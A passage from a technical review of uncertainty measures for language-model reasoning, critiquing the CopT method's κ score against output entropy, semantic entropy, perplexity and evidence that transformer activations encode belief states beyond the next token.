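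Amini and colleagues recommend Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact average where possible. At each position, their estimator computes the full KL divergence between the two next-token distributions by summing over the vocabulary, rather than using only the token the model drew. They prove that the estimator is unbiased, never negative, and at most as variable as k1. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. CopT could adopt this estimator with little extra computation, since its two runs already produce both distributions.

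Applied to one token in the three-route example, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Mean, bits | Standard deviation, bits | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, as in CopT | 0.41 | 0.93 | Yes |
| k3 | 0.41 | 0.95 | No |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 0.41 | 0.42 | No |

The k3 estimator gives no improvement here, because one token in forty is seven times as probable in the mixture as on its own route. Rao–Blackwellisation removes all the noise from drawing the token. The remaining noise comes from the choice of route, and only more drafts could average it out.

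The sampling settings introduce a separate error. Shi and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable, and keep only the most probable candidates, at most 20 tokens that together make up about 95% of the probability. *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for the PyTorch machine-learning library, notes that k3 is unbiased only if the scored tokens are sampled from the distribution that supplies the log-probabilities. The same condition applies to κ, and CopT does not meet it if κ uses the model's unadjusted probabilities, as the formulas suggest. With these settings, each route in the three-route example would always emit its more probable token, and the average score would rise from 0.41 to 0.67 bits.

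### Accuracy and token use

Shi and colleagues tested CopT on ten benchmarks without additional training. They used Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, for mathematics, science and programming, and compared CopT with the same model's ordinary chain of thought. They report two settings for several benchmarks, one that saves tokens at equal or better accuracy and one that aims for the highest accuracy. The table below shows the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

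| Benchmark | Problems | Chain of thought | CopT, saving tokens | CopT, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 95.75% (2,138) | 95.98% (961) | 96.36% (1,813) |
| Math500 (competition maths) | 500 | 96.00% (4,985) | 96.20% (3,609) | 97.60% (4,851) |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 30 | 67.50% (12,924) | – | 70.42% (12,801) |
| HumanEval (short Python tasks) | 164 | 92.68% (2,368) | 94.51% (1,023) | 96.34% (1,842) |
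| LeetCode-Contest (programming contests) | 180 | 59.44% (7,306) | 61.11% (6,993) | 66.11% (7,607) |

On easy benchmarks, CopT used far fewer tokens: 55.1% fewer on GSM8K and 56.8% fewer on HumanEval. At equal or better accuracy, it also cut the average wait per problem by 37% on GSM8K, 20% on Math500 and 69% on HumanEval. On AIME 2025, where few first drafts are likely to be right, it used only 1% fewer tokens.

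The accuracy gains in the token-saving setting are too small to mean much. They are 0.23 percentage points on GSM8K, or three problems out of 1,319, and 0.2 points on Math500, or one problem. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs on the AIME problems but mention no repeated runs for the other benchmarks. Changing the maximum draft length, a parameter they describe as not very sensitive, moved accuracy on Math500 between 94.4% and 97.0%, a range 13 times the gain. Their description of the two settings also suggests that they chose thresholds based on results on the test problems, which would favour CopT over a baseline with nothing to tune.

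The token-saving setting reduced accuracy on the easiest quarter of the LeetCode problems from 57.8% to 51.1% but raised it on the hardest quarter from 43.2% to 54.5%, so an average can hide losses on easy problems.

CopT also compares well with methods that generate text from soft tokens. On GSM8K, both CopT settings scored higher and used fewer tokens than the Soft Thinking method of Zhang and colleagues, which scored 95.38% with 2,073 tokens. This supports using soft tokens to check a draft and ordinary tokens to write it.

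For tasks that involve tools, Shi and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.5 models. On BFCL v4, 2,501 tasks that require the model to call software functions correctly, CopT reduced token use by 40.6% for a two-billion-parameter model and by 44.7% for a 35-billion-parameter one. It raised accuracy by less than half a point for both.

The largest gains came on ZebraArena, where the model solves logic puzzles with a clue missing and has to query a simulated environment over several turns. With the 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy on large puzzles rose from 59.21% to 82.24%, with 19.6% fewer tokens. On medium puzzles it rose from 75.00% to 88.14%, and on small ones from 93.71% to 96.69% with slightly more tokens. These differences are too large to dismiss as noise, unlike the three-problem difference on GSM8K.

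These gains are harder to credit to mutual information. In all the BFCL and ZebraArena tests, τ_r was zero, so CopT could show the model its draft only after a chunk with a negative κ_r. But a KL divergence is never negative. If CopT had calculated the divergence exactly at each position, as Amini and colleagues recommend, it would never have shown the draft. The gains on the large puzzles therefore did not come from accurately measuring when the draft was safe to show.

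Shi and colleagues set τ_a, the threshold for accepting a draft, to 0.3 on BFCL and 1.5 on ZebraArena, and their code page gives 0.6 in an example for Math500, so a user cannot carry a cut-off from one task to another. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 1.5 nats is about 2.2 bits per token. If this were all mutual information, earlier choices in the draft would carry more information about an average token than it takes to pick one of four equally likely words. More probably, part of such a high score comes from soft tokens disturbing the model, which raises the expected score when the mixture assumption fails.

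### How much of the gain is due to the score

The benchmark results are good evidence that drafting first works but much weaker evidence that κ measures I(S;A), because a system that answers easy questions directly and thinks about hard ones will save tokens with any score that separates the two reasonably well. Shi and colleagues report no experiment that estimates I(S;A) another way and compares it with κ.

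The paper's most direct test of κ is an error-detection experiment on GSM8K. It measured precision, the share of flagged drafts that were wrong, at different thresholds. As the threshold rose, κ flagged fewer drafts, and a larger share of them were wrong. The baseline was uniform selection, which picks drafts for further thinking without regard to their content. Its precision was much lower and nearly flat, so κ carries information about errors. But uniform selection is a weak baseline, since any score related to difficulty should beat it, perhaps even the length of the draft. The experiment did not include the obvious alternatives, the entropy of the output and the plain probability of the tokens.

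The test of κ_r on Math500 has a similar gap. Lowering τ_r hid the draft from the model more often, and the model corrected a larger share of its wrong drafts. One would expect the same result if hiding a wrong draft always helps. To show that κ_r identifies the right moments to hide the draft, one would have to compare it with hiding the draft equally often at random.

One ablation does fit the mutual-information account. The final answer to a maths problem is usually in a box, so Shi and colleagues could average the log-ratios over the answer alone instead of the whole draft. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.98% to 96.36%, and the average length fell from 961 to 885 tokens. Accuracy on Math500 rose from 96.20% to 96.40% with 10.9% fewer tokens. If only uncertainty about the answer matters, leaving out the words around it should help, as in the "Working backwards" example. However, the gain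 on GSM8K is five problems, and an average of plain token probabilities might improve for the same reason. Shi and colleagues kept the whole-draft score as the default because many tasks have no answer that a program can easily extract.

*DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar savings without soft tokens. The model writes two drafts with thinking turned off, and it thinks only if their final answers differ. On the same 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B answered 78% of the questions without thinking. Total token use fell by 35%, counting both drafts, compared with 27.6% for CopT. Accuracy was 88.2%, against 85.6% for always thinking, but the difference was not statistically significant. The baselines are too far apart (85.6% here and 96.0% for Shi and colleagues) to show which method is better, but savings of this size do not require κ.

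In 36 of the 59 errors that DART made on these problems, both drafts gave the same wrong answer. Lee and colleagues also found that agreement between drafts was a weak indicator of difficulty on multiple-choice questions, where two drafts often match by chance.

Even a score that the model produces before drafting an answer can give a smooth trade-off between accuracy and computation. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) fine-tunes a model to choose between a short and a long mode, based on the probability it assigns to the short mode. With a threshold of 0.75, the model used the short mode for 62 of 500 maths problems, and overall accuracy was 83.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raised the number to 155 and reduced accuracy to 82.2%. The smooth curves that Shi and colleagues obtain by varying τ_a are therefore not evidence for κ in particular.

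The most informative missing comparison is with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens. κ is the logarithm of the draft's perplexity in the soft-token run minus the logarithm of its perplexity in the ordinary run. *Prolonged Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the ordinary perplexity, which needs no second run. Its model writes a short answer first and reasons at length only if the answer's perplexity looks more typical of wrong answers than of right ones, judged on labelled training examples. With this method, a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model averaged 81.1% accuracy on three text benchmarks with 69 tokens per answer, compared with 78.8% and 115 tokens when it always reasoned.

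A draft can have high perplexity and a κ near zero if it contains improbable words whose probabilities do not depend on earlier choices. The account based on I(S;A) predicts that such words should not raise κ. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives some support to this prediction with an example in which a model assigns the word "At" a probability of only 25.2% at a point where its reasoning is probably not in doubt. Scoring the same drafts both ways could test whether ignoring such words makes κ better than perplexity at finding wrong drafts.

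As of December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated CopT or used κ in later work, although the code is public. The published results all come from one group and two generations of Qwen models. Extending them to closed models will also be hard for anyone outside the companies that run those models, because κ requires next-token probabilities and a way to feed soft tokens into the model, and a text-only interface provides neither.

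## The view that output entropy is the better measure

Many researchers skip the latent state and measure the entropy of the output. They need only the next-token distribution, which every run produces, and no list of states, weights or assumptions about soft tokens. Entropy also includes uncertainty from every source. It is high when the model's state is split between two methods, and equally high when the model uses one method that leaves the answer open.

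*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to decide when a reasoning model should stop thinking. After each paragraph of reasoning, the method temporarily adds the end-of-thinking marker and measures the entropy of the next token, which takes about as much compute as generating one extra token. It ends the reasoning once the entropy levels off, even at a high value. On Math500 and AIME 2025, this cut token use by 12–22% without reducing accuracy.

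A different model can supply the entropy, so the method also works when users can see only the text. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a local four-billion-parameter model to do the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. By contrast, the theorem behind κ requires the same model to write and score a draft.

Wang and colleagues justify their measure as information gain, the entropy of the answer's first token A before reasoning minus its entropy afterwards. Averaged over all the reasoning passages R that the model might write, this difference equals the mutual information I(R;A) only if the distribution of A before reasoning is the average of its distributions afterwards. Useful reasoning does not meet this condition because it makes the right answer more likely on average.

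### What entropy counts and mutual information leaves out

Take a token a that the model emits from state s. Its surprise under the mixture distribution splits into two parts:

−log P-bar(a) = [log P_s(a) − log P-bar(a)] + [−log P_s(a)]

The first bracket is the token's κ score under the mixture assumption, and the second is the surprise that remains for someone who knows the state. Averaging over states and tokens gives:

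H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S)

I(S;A) counts the uncertainty about the token that comes from not knowing the state. H(A|S) counts the uncertainty that the state leaves open. An entropy of one bit can come entirely from either term or from a mixture of the two:

| Situation | H(A), bits | I(S;A), bits | Left within the state, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely methods, one giving "7" with 90% and the other "9" with 90% | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
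| One settled method, giving "7" and "9" with 50% each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two equally likely methods, one certain of "7" and the other of "9" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The main argument for entropy is the case in the second row, where the model is completely uncertain which number is right, yet I(S;A) is zero. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* reports that Wimmer and colleagues objected in 2023 to using mutual information to measure a model's ignorance, arguing that it is better understood as a measure of conflict.

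A model that has settled into one reasoning state may still be guessing at the answer. Mutual information misses this uncertainty because there are no conflicting states. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) raises this objection about uncertainty over a model's parameters, but it applies equally to reasoning states.

Whether the model should reason further depends on why it is guessing. If it has not yet done the arithmetic, further reasoning will probably settle the answer, and an I(S;A) of zero is seriously misleading. If the user asked for any odd number between 6 and 10, both answers are right and further reasoning is unnecessary. Entropy is one bit and I(S;A) is zero in both cases, so neither measure can distinguish them.

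Another advantage of entropy is that the choice of S doesn't change its total, only how that total is divided between the two terms. If S includes both the method and the random number that the program uses to draw the token, S determines the token completely, and I(S;A) in the second row rises from zero to one bit. A researcher therefore has to defend a choice of S when reporting mutual information, but not when reporting entropy.

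However, entropy depends on where one measures it, and the claim that it counts every reason for hesitation is true of H(A) but not of the entropy along a single draft. In the first row, a model that has already committed to a method assigns 90% probability to one number and 10% to the other. An ordinary run therefore has an entropy of 0.469 bits whichever method it followed, and these 0.469 bits are the part that mutual information leaves out. To get the full bit, one has to measure before the model commits, average over several drafts, or use the soft-token run and rely on the mixture assumption.

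CopT could measure both parts without extra computation, because it already computes the average surprise of the draft's tokens in both the soft-token run and the ordinary run. The soft-token average equals κ plus the ordinary average. If the mixture assumption holds, the expected surprise at each position in the soft-token run is H(A). The soft-token average would rise for guesses, but also for harmless variation in wording.

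### Guesses that leave no trace in the score

A token's own uncertainty affects κ only through later tokens, so the boxed number in the earlier example scored zero even though the model was evenly split between "7" and "9".

For a draft of two tokens, under the mixture assumption, the expected sum of the two log-ratios is I(A₁;A₂), the mutual information between the tokens. The entropy of the whole draft is H(A₁) + H(A₂|A₁). For that number followed by a closing bracket, the mutual information is zero and the entropy is one bit.

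The score can therefore depend on details unrelated to how sure the model is. Suppose a model is evenly split between two capitals and always adds the country, writing "Lima, Peru" or "Quito, Ecuador". If each word and comma is one token, the country's log-ratio is one bit, because the country is certain after the capital but has a probability of only 50% after the blend. The score is the average over the three tokens, which is 0.33 bits, or 0.23 nats. If the model leaves out the country, the score is zero. The draft's entropy is one bit in both formats, and CopT would accept either draft at the threshold of 0.3 that Shi and colleagues used on one benchmark.

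A defender of κ can reply that drafts often contain written steps, which show some of the uncertainty earlier. Suppose the model is evenly split between "12" and "14" as an intermediate result. After "12" it answers "7" with 95% probability, and after "14" it answers "9" with 95% probability. The uncertainty about the answer then begins at an earlier token, and I(S;A) at the answer is 0.71 bits.

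This reply works well for problems that the model works through in its draft. In a 20-token draft, though, those 0.71 bits add only 0.036 bits to the per-token average, unless the program scores only the answer. Written steps also don't help if the model is confident until the last step and then guesses.

κ is most likely to be zero on multiple-choice questions, since a draft may contain only a letter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, CopT in its higher-accuracy setting used 16% fewer tokens than ordinary chain of thought and answered four more questions correctly. If every draft had been a bare letter, κ would have been zero for every question and CopT would have treated them all alike, so many of the drafts probably contained some working.

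### Two meanings of "reverse"

In distillation, "reverse KL" means D(student‖teacher), an average over text the student generates. In CopT, the student is the run with ordinary tokens, so P_s comes first.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, use "reverse" for the opposite order. They study ensembles of translation and speech-recognition models, but their formulas also apply to states if P_s replaces the prediction of one ensemble member. For the two methods in the first row of the table above, the averages are:

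| Divergence averaged over the states | Name | Value, bits |
|---|---|---|
| D(P_s‖P-bar) | Mutual information | 0.531 |
| D(P-bar‖P_s) | Reverse mutual information | 0.737 |
| D(P_s‖P_s′), over all pairs of states | Expected pairwise KL | 1.268 |

CopT's "reverse KL" therefore averages to the ordinary mutual information, and "reverse mutual information" is a different quantity.

The third value is the sum of the other two because the log-ratio for a pair of states splits into log(P_s/P-bar) + log(P-bar/P_s′). The first part averages to the mutual information. In the second part, averaging over s turns the token probabilities P_s into P-bar, which gives the reverse mutual information. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) gives the full proof. In the example, half of the pairs match a state with itself and have zero divergence, and the other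 half diverge by 2.536 bits, so the average is 1.268 bits.

The order matters most when a state rules out a token. If one of the two methods never gives "7" and the other sometimes does, the reverse mutual information and the pairwise divergence are both infinite. The mutual information cannot exceed one bit, because there are only two equally likely states. Malinin and Gales also point out that only mutual information splits the total entropy cleanly into two meaningful parts.

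They nevertheless find reverse mutual information attractive because it takes little computation to estimate for an ensemble. The estimate needs samples from the ensemble's averaged prediction, which an ensemble normally uses to generate text anyway. Estimating ordinary mutual information properly requires separate samples from each member. CopT's drafts come from individual states, so they suit ordinary mutual information instead.

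### Different wordings and several right answers

Entropy over tokens rises when a model can phrase one answer in several ways. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% and "France's capital Paris" 25%. The entropy over these three answers is 1.56 bits, although all three name the same city.

Semantic entropy removes this problem by grouping answers by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to check whether pairs of answers imply each other. Answers that do go into the same cluster. The method then adds the probabilities within each cluster and computes the entropy over the clusters. The answers in the Paris example form one cluster, so their semantic entropy is zero.

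The paper tested how well each measure detects wrong answers, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over the words, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden activations.

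The clustering can draw distinctions that do not matter. A model asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer. Longer texts are also difficult because a model may be unsure only about which fact to mention first. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims, generated questions about each claim and measured the semantic entropy of new answers.

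Mutual information has the same weakness if the states differ in wording, and the same fix works. If A stands for the meaning of the answer, I(S;A) can be computed over the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues mention mutual information as another possible measure of uncertainty over meanings. Mutual information has one advantage here, because if every state is equally likely to produce "7" or "seven", this variation falls under H(A|S) and is excluded without clustering. But it also excludes real uncertainty between "7" and "9" within each state.

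Clustering does not help when several answers are right. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several (for example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer. They tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and found that no method was best throughout. For single-answer questions, the best measures combined token probabilities with agreement between sampled answers. When several answers were right, measures based on token probabilities, including the average entropy per token, could do better than measures of agreement.

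In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error on one ambiguous question because it treated the variety of answers as a sign of mistakes. Adding a separate estimate of ambiguity improved predictions for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why entropy works well when only one answer is right. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a very high probability. For example, with two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, neither can have a probability above about 68%. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so high mutual information implies the same thing.

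This guarantee fails when several answers are right. Asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, a model could reasonably say "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%, which roughly matches how often the two names occur in relevant passages of Wikipedia. Its entropy would be about 0.9 bits even though its error would be zero. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the output distribution alone can separate such cases from real ignorance. Mutual information across an ensemble has the same problem, because if each member is certain of a different right answer, the members disagree as much as possible even though their average may be perfect.

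### Entropy and mutual information on the same tests

Recent experiments have compared the two measures directly in language models, but they used model parameters or ensemble members as the hidden variable. Because κ concerns reasoning states, these experiments are only indirect evidence about it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, made small random changes to the weights of a model's attention layers and compared the resulting next-token distributions. At each token of a finished answer, they computed the total entropy of the averaged distribution and the mutual information between the token and the changed weights. They then added up each quantity over the answer and used the sum to detect wrong answers. AUROC, in per cent, was:

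| Model and problems | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math500 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepScaleR (harder maths) | 85.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Math500 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DeepScaleR | 83.6 | 82.9 |

Entropy did better in five of the six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Mutual information did better in the other by 0.4 points, which is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The average entropy within each version of the model, which corresponds to H(A|S), is the part that mutual information discards, yet on these tests it scored within 0.04 points of the total entropy every time. Both measures are sums over tokens, so they tend to be higher for long answers, and some of their success may come from length.

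The gap was much larger on FactScore, a test of factual accuracy, with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Selecting the half of the outputs with the lowest total entropy raised precision from 52.4% to 60.4%, while selecting the half with the lowest mutual information lowered it to 45.3%. On three kinds of logic puzzle, the results for the two measures were within two points of each other.

Mutual information was slightly worse than total entropy at detecting wrong answers across different problems, but better at choosing among many attempts at the same problem. With 256 attempts per Math500 problem and votes weighted by confidence, Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.5% accuracy using mutual information and 63.8% using total entropy.

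Tomov and colleagues compared semantic entropy with mutual information across an ensemble of three models. They measured how often each score correctly ranked two questions by the size of the model's error, with 0.5 again meaning chance. Here the error is the divergence of the model's answers from a reference distribution, which for the ambiguous questions came from counts in Wikipedia. The ranges cover six models:

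| Questions | Semantic entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| MAQA* (several right answers) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |
| AmbigQA* (ambiguous questions) | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, mutual information did better than semantic entropy for four of the six models, including all three tuned to follow instructions. On MAQA*, semantic entropy did better for all six, but it was still close to chance. Scores got worse as the questions became more ambiguous, and on the most ambiguous ones, high uncertainty tended to go with small errors.

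The poor results on ambiguous questions fit a general limit in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026). The less information a score carries about whether an answer is correct, the closer its AUROC must be to 0.5. If half the answers are correct and the score carries 0.01 nats of that information, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.64. The paper also proves that the AUROC of entropy can be arbitrarily close to chance, because right and wrong continuations can have almost identical entropy patterns. The general limit applies to any score, including κ.

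Grünefeld and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty over the course of its reasoning predicts a correct final answer. They summarised each uncertainty measure by its average early, midway and late in the reasoning, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. Classifiers that used only entropy reached an AUROC of up to 0.78. Those that used an estimate of parameter uncertainty, calculated from variance instead of mutual information, did slightly worse.

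They also measured uncertainty about the next token of the reasoning and about the model's final answer. Uncertainty about the next token predicted correctness slightly better, though one would expect the opposite if only answer-relevant uncertainty mattered.

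## The view that internal uncertainty matters even when the next token is settled

I(S;A) and output entropy both describe a single token, but a model usually writes many more, and two states that predict the same next token can predict different later ones. *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives a simple example. A block of text starts with 0 or 1 at even odds, continues with a row of identical separators, and ends by repeating the first digit. Let S be the first digit. At each separator position, the token is certain regardless of S, so its entropy and its mutual information with S are both zero. At the last position, S determines the token, and the mutual information is one bit.

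By the definition used so far, uncertainty about the first digit is therefore harmless at every position before the last. Researchers who prefer to measure the internal state disagree, because the model has to retain the digit across all those separators and, they argue, no measure of the next token detects this.

### Adding up information over several tokens

The chain rule of mutual information relates what one token reveals about S to what a whole passage reveals:

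I(S; A₁…Aₙ) = Σ_t I(S; A_t | A₁…A_{t−1})

Term t is the uncertainty about S that token A_t removes for someone who has already read the earlier tokens. It equals H(S|A₁…A_{t−1}) − H(S|A₁…A_t). The rule holds because the intermediate entropies cancel in the sum, leaving H(S) − H(S|A₁…Aₙ), which is the mutual information between S and the passage.

No term can be negative, so the first one, I(S;A₁), can be smaller than the total but never larger. In the block of separators, every term except the last is zero.

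Shi and colleagues derive an average of I(S_t;A_t) over a draft. If S_t is the same variable at every position, this average is the chain-rule sum divided by the draft's length. CopT can therefore respond to differences that appear several tokens later, if they appear before the draft ends.

### Two random bits and their XOR

In the separator example, the last token repeats S. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a more interesting case, the random-random-XOR process. This process repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The possible triples are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely.

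Let S be the first bit of a triple:

| Next token | If S is 0 | If S is 1 | Information about S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bit | 0 or 1, even odds | 0 or 1, even odds | 0 bits |
| Third bit, after a second bit of 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Third bit, after a second bit of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The two states give the same distribution for the second bit, so I(S;A) is zero for that bit. Given the second bit, the third fully determines S, so by the chain rule the two bits together carry 0 + 1 = 1 bit of information about S.

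Any two bits of the process are independent, and the pattern appears only when three are examined together. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) points out that the power spectrum, a standard test based on pairs, cannot distinguish the process from pure noise. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a similar problem for sequences that follow strict rules. For any two states, the paper separates the continuations that both allow from the shortest ones that only one allows. In this process, the next bit can be 0 or 1 whether the first bit was 0 or 1. The shortest continuations possible only after a 0 are 00 and 11, so a test that checks one token at a time cannot detect the difference between the two states.

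The example also shows that the terms of the chain rule depend on each other. *IAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason in fewer tokens, applies the rule with the final answer in place of S and credits each reasoning token according to its term. It states that the k tokens with the largest terms best preserve the information in the whole passage, which is not true in general. If the answer is the third bit, the second bit's term is one bit, but the second bit alone gives no information about the answer. If one could keep only one token, even a weak clue elsewhere in the passage would preserve more information.

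### Belief states with the same prediction

Suppose an observer joins the stream of bits partway through and does not know where the current triple began. There are five possible hidden states: a new triple is about to start, the first bit was 0, the first bit was 1, the next bit must be 0, or the next bit must be 1. The observer's belief state is a probability distribution over these five states, updated after every bit. More generally, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts all the remaining text, not just the next token, as well as the full past would.

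Before seeing any bits, the observer gives "new triple" a probability of 1/3 and each of the other states 1/6. Suppose a 0 arrives. The observer multiplies each state's probability by its chance of producing a 0, moves that probability to the state that follows, and rescales the results to sum to one:

| Hidden state | Belief after seeing 0 | Belief after seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New triple about to start | 1/3 | 1/3 |
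| First bit was 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First bit was 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Next bit must be 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Next bit must be 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Both beliefs give the next bit even odds, but they lead to different predictions about the bits after it. Under either belief, the entropy of the hidden state is 1.92 bits. The next bit reveals only 0.33 bits of this, while a long enough stream reveals all of it.

Continuing in this way produces 36 belief states. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) divides them into 31 that occur only while the observer is working out where the triples begin and five that recur forever after that. In three of those five, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

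### What small transformers retain

Shai and colleagues expected a network trained only to predict the next token to keep distinctions that do not affect that token. During training, the network also has to predict the tokens that follow, and if it has lost the first bit by the time it reaches the third, it can only guess. To reach the lowest possible error, it must keep everything about the past that helps predict any later token.

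They tested this by training a transformer on the random-random-XOR process. They then ran sequences through it, recorded the activation vector a at every position, and calculated the correct belief state b for each one. A linear regression found the matrix W and the vector c that minimise the average squared error of the approximation:

b ≈ Wa + c

For this process, b has five entries, one for each hidden state. The regression does not change the network. If the activations contained only the next-token prediction, no choice of W and c could separate belief states that share a prediction.

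The regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but worked when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one vector. To check the fit, they measured the distances the regression gave between pairs of belief states. These closely matched the distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

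The comparison between 0.95 and 0.31 is somewhat lopsided, because the regression was fitted to the belief states and would naturally resemble them more. The high value is still good evidence that the activations contain more than the next-token prediction. Some of the controls come from a different process, Mess3, which has three hidden states. In Mess3, a regression fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and it found no relationship when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which activation.

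The failure on the final layer makes sense because that layer only has to supply the next-token probabilities, so distinctions that don't affect them can disappear before it. Attention at later positions can still use activations from earlier layers, which is how the first bit can affect the third. A search of only the final layer or the output may therefore miss these distinctions. A failed regression would not prove that they are absent either, because a hand-built transformer predicts the process perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states.

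These networks were tiny for language models, with at most five hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens. Networks may keep less information beyond what the next token requires when there are more states. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained five kinds of network on transcripts of the board game Othello. They then fine-tuned each network on small sets of examples that gave every board position a random label, and checked whether it treated different boards differently. All five were more likely to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. On a score for distinguishing boards, where 1 is best, the transformer reached 0.62, compared with 0.84 for one that had not been trained on any games. When a network was fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, its boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the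 real ones.

The two results are compatible because a distinction can be present in the activations without having much influence. Shai and colleagues tested what a regression can extract from the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. However, the Othello result weakens the assumption that a model trained on next tokens will keep every distinction that might matter later.

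### A hidden variable planted in natural-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) runs a similar test on ordinary-looking English. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English, so Jerpelea added a hidden variable to text generated by Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. At each token, he nudged the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of components.

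The active direction was the hidden variable. At each token it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight, so it typically lasted about 20 tokens. The text still looked fairly ordinary. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on them, without giving it any information about the directions.

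Because he knew the rules of the ring and could compute the writer's token probabilities under each direction, he could calculate the best possible belief about the active direction at every token. A linear regression from the new model's activations to this belief reached an R² of 0.49 in the best layer. The most probable direction in the regression's prediction was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer, who had access to the writer's probabilities.

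A second model learned from text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions, not just to a neighbour. Its R² on the original documents was 0.41. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to the first model having learned which directions can follow which. In support of this, the two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where that information is useless.

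He also averaged the first model's activations for each direction, again using only text from before the first switch. In one plane, the eight averages lay roughly on a circle in the order of the ring. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders, although the circle accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages. The order of the ring affects only what happens after a switch, so the model had apparently learned something about the text further ahead.

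The active direction slightly changes the probabilities of every token, so the experiment is not a pure case of agreement on the next token. Jerpelea estimates that each token provides about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about which direction is active. If a direction stays active for 20 tokens, this could add up to 1 to 2 nats, and identifying one of eight equally likely directions takes 2.08 nats. An effect that looks negligible at any single token can therefore reveal most of the information about the hidden variable within a paragraph.

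### Later outputs in the activations of language models

Models not trained for such an experiment also carry information about what they will write later. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to explain its reasoning before choosing an option. For a question about osteoclasts, cells that break down bone, the explanation began "Osteoclasts are cells that", which fits either option. Ashok and May trained a linear classifier to predict the model's eventual choice from its activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

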